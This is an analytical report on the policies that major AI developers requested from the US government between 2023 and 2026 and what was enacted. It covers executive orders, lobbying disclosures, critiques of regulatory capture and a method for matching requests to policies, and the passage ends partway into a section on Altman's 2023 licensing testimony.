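# What AI developers asked of the US government and what it enacted, 2023–2026

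## The policies, the developers and the record of their requests

Since 2023 the US government has made policy on advanced artificial intelligence mostly through presidential orders, agency actions and agreements with companies, and hardly at all through acts of Congress. The companies that train the most capable models have argued for and against these policies throughout. In this report, "the developers" are the six that matter most: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Chip makers such as Nvidia, investors and trade groups also lobby on AI, but for their own interests. A "request" is a policy that a developer asked for in a dated public document, in testimony or in a filing, so that anyone can compare it with what the government later did.

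President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report to the government if they trained a model with more than a set amount of computation, known as a compute threshold. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and six months later his White House published an AI Action Plan. Under both presidents, the Commerce Department has run a small institute that tests AI models by agreement with the companies. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its newest name, CAISSI, appears in the headline of FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), published in late October.

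Critics disagree about what the developers gained. Some accuse them of stressing danger to win rules that would burden smaller rivals, some of invoking a race against China to win deregulation and favours, and some of making promises to avoid binding duties. Others think officials simply did what they already wanted.

### What binds a company

Legal duties backed by penalties nearly always come from Congress, directly or indirectly. The direct form is the statute, a bill that both houses pass and the president signs. Courts enforce statutes against companies, and a statute can override state law (pre-emption). Congress has passed narrow AI statutes, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 on intimate images posted without the subject's consent. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that there was still no comprehensive AI statute on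 2 December 2026.

Pre-emption of state AI laws shows how much the form of a policy matters. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists what followed: an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced the next month, is still a bill.

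An executive order is a written directive from the president, chiefly to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (2021), a primer by Richards for the Congressional Research Service, explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power delegated by Congress. Biden could require private companies to report because he relied on an existing statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950. Without such a statute, an order directs agencies and affects companies indirectly, for example by changing what the government buys from them. A later president can revoke an order with a signature, and Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months.

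Congress can also let an agency write rules. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the usual steps. The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments, typically for at least 30 days, reviews them, and publishes the final rule with its responses. A valid rule is as binding on companies as a statute, but a court can strike it down if, for example, the agency acted arbitrarily. Rules on military and foreign affairs can skip the comment stage, and the 2018 law behind most export controls also exempts those controls from it. The Commerce Department can therefore restrict chip sales before hearing objections.

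The AI Action Plan is an advisory document "without force of law", according to an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The three executive orders Trump signed alongside it, on "woke AI" in government, data-centre permits and AI exports, do bind agencies.

On 29 September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised the White House internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Of the six developers this report covers, only Microsoft is missing from that list. The agreement is voluntary, so each company can choose how far to follow it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The administration has not said how it will monitor the promises, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press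 story published by ABC News. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, but this does not amount to a duty to test models. Binding requirements may follow. A presidential task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to consider whether AI laboratories should have to notify the government of security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

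### Timeline, May 2023 to November 2026

Of the federal steps in this list, only the reporting requirement in Order 14110 and the Commerce Department's chip rules put a legal duty directly on companies.

| Date | Event | Form and force |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testifies before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Testimony; no force |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies, including every developer but xAI, make safety commitments to the White House | Voluntary |
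| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Order 14110 | Binds agencies; reporting duty for some developers |
| November 2023 | The Commerce Department announces the AI Safety Institute | Testing body without power to compel |
| 29 August 2024 | The institute announces testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary |
| 13 January 2025 | The Commerce Department issues its AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports | Agency rule; most duties start in May |
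| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Order 14110 through Order 14148 | Executive order |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Order 14179 and calls for an action plan within 180 days | Binds agencies |
| 6 February 2025 | The White House asks the public for ideas for the plan | Request for information; no force |
| 15 March 2025 | The comment period closes | |
| 24 April 2025 | The White House publishes 10,068 comments | |
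| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department says it will rescind the Diffusion Rule | Withdrawal of a rule |
| June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames the institute CAISI | Administrative |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate removes the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill | Defeat of a would-be statute |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan; Trump signs three related orders | Plan advisory; orders bind agencies |
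| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Order 14365 against state AI laws | Binds agencies |
| December 2025 | The administration agrees to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers | Export licensing |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House proposes a national framework for AI legislation | Proposal |
| 23 July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | Bill |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump renames AI "Super Intelligence" in federal usage; six companies sign the accord | Order binds agencies; accord voluntary |
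| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Advisory |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | |
| 16 November 2026 | The Commerce Department issues a rule on Chinese firms' renting of restricted chips abroad | Interim rule, binding |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan outlines a FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws stand | Proposal |

### Six companies with different things to protect

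OpenAI and Anthropic make their money from their models, through subscriptions and paid access for other firms' software. They keep their leading models closed, meaning that the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) stay on servers the company controls. Both rent much of their computing power from larger firms that also invest in them: Microsoft in OpenAI's case, Amazon and Google in Anthropic's. A rule that made training slower or more expensive would affect their main product.

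Google and Meta can pay for AI with advertising revenue. Google also rents out cloud computing and designs its own AI chips, so it depends less on Nvidia than the others do. Meta has no large cloud business, and from 2023 to 2025 it released its main models, the Llama family, with open weights that others could download and adapt. A restriction on publishing weights would have disrupted Meta's strategy far more than Anthropic's. Microsoft earns its money from software and cloud services and sells other companies' models along with its own. xAI, Elon Musk's company, sells a chatbot tied to his social network and trains its models in its own data centres on Nvidia chips. It has also sued over Colorado's AI law, a route the others have mostly not taken.

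Nvidia loses sales when export controls block its chip sales to China, while a developer that competes with Chinese laboratories may gain from their shortage of chips.

In a Harvard study, *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 submissions to the government closely and used software to sort the full set of comments. They found that older suppliers of business technology tended to present themselves as advocates of responsible AI, while the frontier laboratories and internet platforms leaned towards speed and deregulation. Anthropic, which stressed safety, was the notable exception.

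The team sorted the filings with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, after checking it against OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, so the products of two developers graded the developers' own filings. The two models agreed on about 99% of labels for type of institution but only about 85% for outlook. The broad split is believable because people also read the main filings, but a single company's label is weaker evidence.

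### Where the requests are on record

Testimony is the most vivid source but the least precise. Witnesses answer senators on the spot and may support "regulation" without specifying who would regulate whom. Policy papers are more careful, but companies choose when to publish them and what to leave out. OpenAI's March 2025 proposal, which sought regulatory relief in exchange for working with the government, was both a public paper and a response to an official call for comment.

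Lobbying disclosures are required by law, but they reveal little about what a company wanted. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, lobbyists must file quarterly reports giving their client, the issues, the bodies they contacted and the income or expense involved. The U.S. House of Representatives instructs them to name "only the houses or agencies" they contacted, so a filing may record "Senate" without naming the senator. It also need not state the client's position. Anthropic's report for the third quarter of 2026 included Trump's order renaming AI, but the entry does not show whether Anthropic supported it. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) likewise notes that spending does not prove a result and that listing a bill does not reveal support or opposition.

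Anthropic reported spending $2.11 million on lobbying that quarter and OpenAI $1.53 million, records for both. Nvidia reported $2.15 million, but it used a different definition, from the tax code, so Infobae cautioned against a direct comparison. The older companies still spend more. Meta's $5.9 million was the highest figure in Big Tech, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter and Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), which relayed figures from The Verge. These totals cover everything a company lobbies on, and for Google or Meta much of that has nothing to do with frontier AI.

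### The 2025 request for information

The best single record of the developers' requests dates from early 2025, when several of them answered the same question within a few weeks. Order 14179 had set a deadline for a plan, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy consulted the public before that deadline. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) appeared in the Federal Register on 6 February and accepted replies until the end of 15 March. Each person or institution could submit one response of up to 15 pages on any AI topic, including chips, energy, procurement and export controls.

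An agency that proposes a rule must publish its responses to public comments. The officials behind the request for information (RFI) promised only to take replies "into consideration", and they did not have to explain why they adopted one idea and dropped another. Respondents also had to agree that the government could reuse their words "without attribution", so staff could copy a paragraph from a company's letter into the plan without citing it. The lack of a citation therefore doesn't show that a letter had no influence, and a close match in wording is at most a clue that it did.

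The officials had already written in the notice that Biden's order "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate in AI". A developer who asked for lighter regulation in March was agreeing with them, so the later match on that point is weak evidence that developers influenced the policy. Matches on specific requests, where the administration had not yet made its position known, are better evidence.

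The count of replies changed as officials processed them. Mintz (2025), a law firm, put it at 8,755 on 21 March. *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, a page by NITRD, the federal office that collected the replies, gives a final count of 10,068, which excludes duplicates and replies that did not address the question. On 24 April the White House (2025) announced their publication and described a seven-week comment period, although the notice's dates allow just over five weeks. Anyone could then read the companies' requests for three months before the plan appeared.

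By the IAPP's count, about 755 of the replies came from organisations and most of the rest from individuals. The respondents chose to answer a federal notice, so the collection is not the representative snapshot of American opinion that Carvão and colleagues call it. It is more useful for studying the developers. The 45 submissions that the Harvard team read closely include ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but none from xAI.

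### What stays out of sight

Companies prepared all of these records for others to read. RFI respondents had to certify that their letters contained no confidential business information. Private communications between companies and the government become known only when someone discloses them. Drafts of an executive order pass between agencies and the president's lawyers, often through three or more rounds of comments, as Richards describes, and the public has no right to comment on them.

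Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months and cultivated a close relationship with Trump before the administration agreed to the H200 sales, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but the company's quarterly filings list "export controls" and the names of government bodies. The developers have similar access to Trump. Their executives met him at the White House on the day they signed the September accord, and the renaming order came straight after that summit, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Nobody outside the meeting has a full account of what each side asked for.

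Contacts inside the government can also stay private. The public learned that the institute's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office only because two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity. A developer may therefore have asked for more in private than it did in public, or for something different, and a policy that matches no public request may still have resulted from a private one.

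## What each critique predicts, and how a request is matched with a policy

Much of the contact between companies and officials stays private, so critics of the developers mostly infer a company's strategy from its motives. They look at what the company says about AI and ask who would gain if officials believed it. Critics with quite different theories can all quote real company statements. Comparing what companies requested with what the government enacted can help to choose between these theories, but only if it is clear beforehand what each one predicts.

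### Danger as a barrier to entry

Suppose a new safety rule costs every AI company $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $20 million. According to the entrenchment critique, the established company may therefore welcome the rule, and may talk up the danger to get it. The critique draws on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and use it for their own benefit. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarises his reasoning: a firm with a large stake in a rule has more reason to lobby officials than do consumers who each lose a little. Officials may favour the industry even without bribes, because they depend on its expertise or expect to work there later.

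Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes AI statutes partly on this ground. He expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and he would leave most AI harms to older, general law on fraud, contracts and injury. His argument applies to any law written for a single technology, whoever proposes it. It gives a reason to distrust the resulting law but doesn't explain why a particular developer asked for one.

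The best-known accusation against a single developer came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser. On 14 October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry has bent regulation to serve its own interests over the public's. Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He was replying to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, who had shared an essay in which he said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

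Anthropic replied mostly by stressing how far it agreed with the administration. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and described the company as "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after the post, chief executive Dario Amodei replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), endorsing Vice President JD Vance's recent remarks on AI. He objected to "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's positions and noted that it had publicly praised Trump's orders on AI competitiveness, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025). Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) quoted his view that governing AI's effects on society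 should be "a matter of policy over politics". LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's side, according to Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025). Stressing agreement doesn't really answer Sacks, because a company can agree with the White House about competitiveness and still want state laws that hurt start-ups.

Amodei came closer to an answer in July 2026, when he set out alternatives to a ban on open-weight models. Protecting AI companies from competition "has never been my goal", he said, according to Quartz (2026). He asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to authoritarian governments, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs), and safety testing of all sufficiently capable models. His denial proves little, but his proposals are informative because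 chip controls and limits on distillation would fall mainly on Chinese rivals, while testing every capable model would also burden American companies, including Anthropic.

The history of the technology industry gives the entrenchment critique only limited support. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, observes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out and have more often exploited existing ones. Experts interviewed in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, were similarly doubtful. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition. One expert thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered next to the cost of "billion-dollar training runs". Another thought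 developers had no such aim because they had yet to commercialise their products, but OpenAI and Anthropic now depend on selling theirs. A former congressional staffer described a subtler motive that neither objection rules out. Large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, so that competitors have to spend as much while the large companies spend nothing extra.

### Rivalry as an argument for favours

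The race critique concerns what developers gain when officials fear losing to China. If officials believe every month of delay helps China, safety rules look to them like help for China, and faster permits, cheap energy and federal contracts look like national defence.

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, an independent research institute, told a journalist that the AI Action Plan "reads like the wish list for Silicon Valley's big A.I. firms". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief policy officer, wrote on LinkedIn that the plan would "fuel growth, opportunity, and innovation for everyone, everywhere". They agree that OpenAI liked the plan but disagree about whether what suits OpenAI suits everyone else. Comparing requests with policies cannot settle that disagreement.

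*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane et al., 2026) found that the most common arguments accompanying industry influence were that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. The team also documented former policymakers who went on to advise or work for major AI companies, large donations to political parties, and public officials who owned shares in companies they regulated, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. These are opportunities for influence, but they don't show whether a particular shareholder or donor changed a particular policy.

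The legal scholar Gilad Abiri puts more of the blame on governments. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes safer by dismantling its oversight of AI to dominate the technology. He attributes this belief to policymakers in many countries since 2022. If he is right, officials may have been eager for the race argument before any company pressed it on them.

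Anthropic is hard to match with a single critique. Sacks accused it of spreading fear, but Amodei also appealed to the race in his reply, writing that Anthropic and the administration both wanted America to secure its lead in AI. A developer can stress danger and rivalry in different forums or in the same letter, so a critic can fit the company to almost any of the critiques by picking one quotation.

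### Promises in place of duties

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) gives the most detailed version of the minimising critique. It builds on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 distinguished two ways a company can reduce what a law costs it: avoiding the law and changing it. The paper argues that safety techniques can be used to change the law, with model evaluations (tests of what a model can do) as a leading example.

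They describe a feedback loop. Developers present evaluations as rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, so a company's promise to add safeguards at that point seems sufficient and a legal duty seems unnecessary. Developers also call the science of evaluation young, which gives legislators a reason to wait and governments a reason to fund more research. That research makes evaluations look more rigorous, and so makes the voluntary promise look more adequate.

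Both halves of the loop appear in developers' public statements. OpenAI told the government in 2023 that the science of evaluating AI risk was "nascent". In 2024 Amodei used the same point in a letter on SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review on the largest companies' most advanced models. He wrote that the youth of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety techniques fail, and the developers may well have been right that the science was immature, even if the claim also served their interests. Amodei's wording leaves room for later or less prescriptive laws, so the better test of his sincerity is what Anthropic supports as the science improves.

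The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* combines this critique with the race critique. It treats the testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the government in August 2024 as proof that officials had accepted regulation "led by industry-centered expertise". It contrasts the agreements with SB 1047, which much of the industry fought even though it covered only a narrow class of models.

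Most of the experts in the 2024 interviews shared the worry that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Far fewer feared rules designed to keep competitors out. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If so, the public record makes developers look more supportive of binding rules than they are, which would make the entrenchment critique look stronger than it should.

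### Officials with plans of their own

All these critics assume that developers influenced officials. The official-agenda explanation is that officials largely acted on their own priorities. Trump's White House, for instance, had condemned Biden's order before any company responded to the administration's call for ideas for the Action Plan.

Officials' opinions have also changed under the same president. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute and complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". Less than a year later the administration's scorn for safety concerns had turned into "something that resembles a mild panic", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. By then the National Security Agency was using a new AI model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. Officials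 had seen the capability for themselves, so lobbying is less needed to explain their alarm, although a developer built the model.

The explanation that officials already wanted a policy has a weakness that is hard to fix. It doesn't explain why they wanted it, and companies may be part of the reason. Sacks, for example, came to the White House from an industry that invests in AI start-ups.

### What the record should look like

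The table lists what we should expect to find if each account were the full explanation. "Urgency" needs to be split by subject, because a person can be too worried about China and not worried enough about dangerous models.

| Account | What developers ask for | What the government grants | What it refuses | Officials' sense of urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | Licences, compulsory tests, limits on open weights | Binding rules that cost small firms most | Exemptions that smaller rivals want | Inflated about danger |
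| Race | Fewer rules, pre-emption, permits, energy and contracts, with China as the reason | Deregulation and public support | Duties that would slow the developers | Inflated about China, deflated about danger |
| Minimising | Voluntary commitments, industry standards, more research before legislation | Agreements without penalties | Binding duties that others propose | Deflated about danger |
| Official agenda | Anything; some requests happen to fit | Whatever officials had already announced, whoever asked | Whatever conflicts with their plans, even if every developer asks | Formed without the developers |

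A binding licence that the developers had asked for would support the entrenchment critique and count heavily against the minimising one. The race and minimising critiques are harder to separate, since both predict few legal duties. Requests for favours are the best way to tell them apart. A company that merely wants to avoid regulation does not need federal land or faster environmental permits, so many such requests would point to the race critique.

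The race critique and the official-agenda explanation both predict deregulation under Trump, so the requests his administration refused are the most useful evidence. If several developers asked for something and the administration did the opposite, officials were evidently following their own plan on that point. When the same request failed in 2023 and succeeded in 2025, the change of administration is a simpler explanation than better lobbying, though the lobbying changed too.

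The urgency column is the hardest to check because a critic who calls officials' alarm inflated has to know how alarmed they should have been, and experts dispute that. The record can show that officials grew more worried after a company published a warning, but not that the warning was wrong.

### Matching a request with a policy

A fair comparison of one request with one policy takes five steps.

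1. Find the earliest dated document in which the developer made the request, and check that it came before the policy. A letter in favour of an order that the president has already signed is applause.
2. Record how specific the request was. It may state only an aim, such as faster permits. It may name an instrument, such as an exemption from a particular environmental review. Or it may supply exact wording or a number.
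3. List who else asked for the same thing, including chip makers, trade groups, think tanks and critics of the industry.
4. Look for earlier announcements by officials, in orders, speeches, campaign promises and the text of the call for comments itself.
5. Code the outcome as granted, partly granted, refused or unrequested, and record separately whether the policy binds anyone.

A specific match is stronger evidence of influence because many people can share an aim, but few choose the same number by chance. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer starts with a one-in-five chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a developer's request caused a policy. If the request and the policy share only an aim, the match might be 90% likely with influence and 80% likely without it. Multiplying the odds by 90/80 raises the chance only to about 22%. If both contain the same unusual threshold, say 137 megawatts,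 the match might be 50% likely with influence and 2% likely without it. Multiplying by 50/2 gives odds of 25 to 4, or a chance of about 86%.

If a trade group had also proposed 137 megawatts, officials could have taken the figure from the group, so the match might be 40% likely even if the developer had no effect. The chance that the developer caused the policy would then fall back to about 24%. But the group's letter may itself be the developer's request, since large companies may have more say over their associations' positions than small ones, as some of the experts in the 2024 interviews pointed out.

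The last step requires more judgement than the list suggests. If a company asks for a law and the White House publishes a plan that recommends one, the request is coded "partly granted", because the law has not been enacted. A request that the final policy does not mention is coded "refused", even though officials may never have read the letter. Recording legal force separately prevents the common mistake of treating a sentence in an advisory plan as equal to a rule with fines attached.

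### An invented example

If a developer makes ten requests in a letter to the White House, and five months later the government publishes a policy that grants seven of them, the developer's attainment rate is 70%. A critic could fairly call that policy friendly to the company.

A search of earlier speeches and orders then shows that officials had announced four of the ten measures before the letter arrived. The government granted all four, but these matches cannot show that the letter had an effect, so the analyst excludes them. The government granted three of the remaining six requests, so the rate falls to 50%.

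The lower figure is more useful but also more fragile, because it is based on only six requests and recoding one moves the rate by about 17 percentage points. The count also depends on how the analyst divides the letter. If one of the seven granted requests were counted as three, the original rate would be 9 out of 12, or 75%, with no change in the policy. Comparing two developers' rates is therefore risky unless the same person has divided both letters in the same way.

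Removing the four earlier announcements could also be too strict. The developer might have suggested them privately the previous year, in which case the analyst has excluded the clearest cases of influence. The 70% figure probably overstates what the letter achieved, while the 50% figure may leave out what the company achieved before writing it. Even the 50% figure needs a comparison, because the developer's success rate would not be unusual if a consumer group that opposed the company also had half its requests granted.

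### Agreement, influence and capture

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a rule's match with one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. Wei and colleagues adapt his and other scholars' work into a definition under which a policy counts as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence exerted on policymakers through particular mechanisms. A good policy that industry lobbied for therefore does not count.

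Both parts are difficult to show for AI. In 17 interviews, experts named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Experts can therefore disagree about whether a policy that gives up some caution for faster innovation is capture or a reasonable tradeoff. The second part requires showing a causal chain from the company to the official, and matching wording does not establish one. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a study by Georgetown University student Dinesh, treats similarity between the companies' comments and the Action Plan as a sign of influence without establishing that chain.

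Research on ordinary federal rules gives some idea of how often comments change policy. Early studies found little sign that business had undue influence. Later studies with more data, by Susan Webb Yackee, Jason Webb Yackee and others, including their *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature and contrasts it with Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Love found that when an agency cited a public comment, it left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from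 well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record to defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

These findings are compatible, because businesses can do better than other commenters even if most comments, including their own, change nothing. But all of this research concerns proposed rules. For the Action Plan, the executive orders and the testing agreements, there are no official replies to comments to examine.

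Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register for AI terms and kept 40 dockets (files of comments on a proposed rule or a request for information) from ten agencies. All 40 dockets had led to a government response. They held 13,698 comments. The team dropped comments under two pages, which came mostly from individuals, along with duplicates and attachments, leaving 2,664. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the citations, and the team checked the results against 101 comments marked up by hand. The model scored above 0.8 out of 1 on the main citation measures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 helped classify sources that simpler methods could not place.

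At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society and trade groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. University comments cited research articles at about eight times the business rate, while businesses mostly cited websites. Civil society groups cited every type of evidence more often than businesses did. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information, and they noted that businesses' thin sourcing fits poorly with industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

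Self-citation did not distinguish businesses from other commenters either. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them produced 54.8% of the self-citations. Ten of the 38 were businesses and 13 were civil society groups. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was preprints (papers that had not yet passed peer review), compared with 39% for universities.

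Tran and colleagues did not measure what the comments achieved, because many of the dockets have not produced a regulation. They counted citations without judging how commenters used them. Their "business" category also includes both large developers and any other firm that commented on AI, and a well-known developer may need fewer citations to get officials' attention. So the study weakens one theory of how companies influence officials, but not the others. The researchers point out that industry has large advantages in the media, in lobbying and in testimony to Congress.

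### Other routes to officials

Wei and colleagues asked their experts about those other routes in 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The experts were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewers showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

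Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. The funding and steering of academic research came up in ten, and control over information that only companies hold, such as the contents of a model's training data, came up in nine. Executives' social and technical prestige came up in seven, as did influence through the media. One expert thought officials sometimes adopt a chief executive's views because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

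These numbers count experts' opinions about influence, not instances of it. The interviews took place before Trump returned to office, when most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy. A prepared table may have prompted some answers, and the interviews excluded developers' staff, who know most about what companies ask for in private. Even so, the prominence of agenda-setting matters for the matching procedure, because an agenda forms before anyone publishes a request for information. If a company has already persuaded officials to see AI as a contest with China, it can write a modest letter, and comparing that letter with the policy will miss most of what the company did.

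Lobbying disclosures offer a rough measure of effort. According to figures from the advocacy group Public Citizen, cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI had risen 120% in a year by 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. Dinesh added up the companies' federal lobbying from 2020 to August 2025 using data from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics. He also counted the bills each company lobbied on in 2024 and identified those whose titles mentioned AI, algorithms or deepfakes. The table shows his figures beside the quarterly ones reported in autumn 2026.

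| Company | Total, 2020 to August 2025 | A quarter in 2026 | Bills lobbied on, 2024 | With AI terms in the title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $90.9 million | $5.9 million | 43 | 11 |
| Google | $58.2 million | over $3 million | 103 | 22 |
| Microsoft | $44.2 million | at least $2 million | 126 | 30 |
| OpenAI | $2.6 million | $1.53 million | 9 | 9 |
| Anthropic | $1.4 million | $2.11 million | 4 | 4 |
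| Nvidia | $2.2 million | $2.15 million (tax-code definition) | 1 | 1 |

Anthropic spent more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the entire earlier period, and OpenAI spent more than half as much. xAI does not appear in Dinesh's count. Filtering bills by title is crude, since a defence or budget bill can contain AI provisions without mentioning them in its title. It still matched every bill on OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists, but only about a quarter of those on Meta's, Google's and Microsoft's.

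Anthropic's and OpenAI's record spending came more than a year after the Action Plan, so it cannot have influenced it. Companies may also spend most when they are losing or when Congress is about to vote, in which case a rising total would be a sign of trouble rather than success.

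## Executive Order 14110: licensing requested, reporting enacted

The developers' best-known request was for licensing. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. The agency would set tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself onto other computers, and outside experts would audit the results. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the agency should be able to put a company out of business, Altman agreed, according to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*.

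Altman did not want licensing to slow down small companies, individual researchers or open-source models. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where a law should draw the line, he said the easiest measure was the amount of computation that goes into a model, but he gave no figure. He would have preferred to license models by what they can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour, or helping to create new biological agents. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was not needed for current models but for artificial general intelligence, which he said might take a long time. The law OpenAI was asking for would therefore not have applied to anything it then sold.

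Others at the hearing also wanted licences. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who testified beside Altman, asked for a safety review like the one for new drugs, and Graham compared AI with nuclear power plants, which need a licence. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for risky uses of AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied this hearing and five later ones by the same subcommittee, with 21 witnesses in all. She argues that the witnesses, overwhelmingly from the technology industry, told stories about AI that made some kinds of regulation look infeasible or even anti-American. At the first hearing, though, the two company witnesses, Altman and Montgomery, disagreed about whether to create a new agency.

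The request earned OpenAI some goodwill. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, told reporters that Altman was "night and day" compared with other chief executives, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*.

### The requests on paper

OpenAI asked for less in writing. Altman's (2023) *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* suggested "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold. The "or" matters because a company can register by giving notice, without getting the permission that a licence requires.

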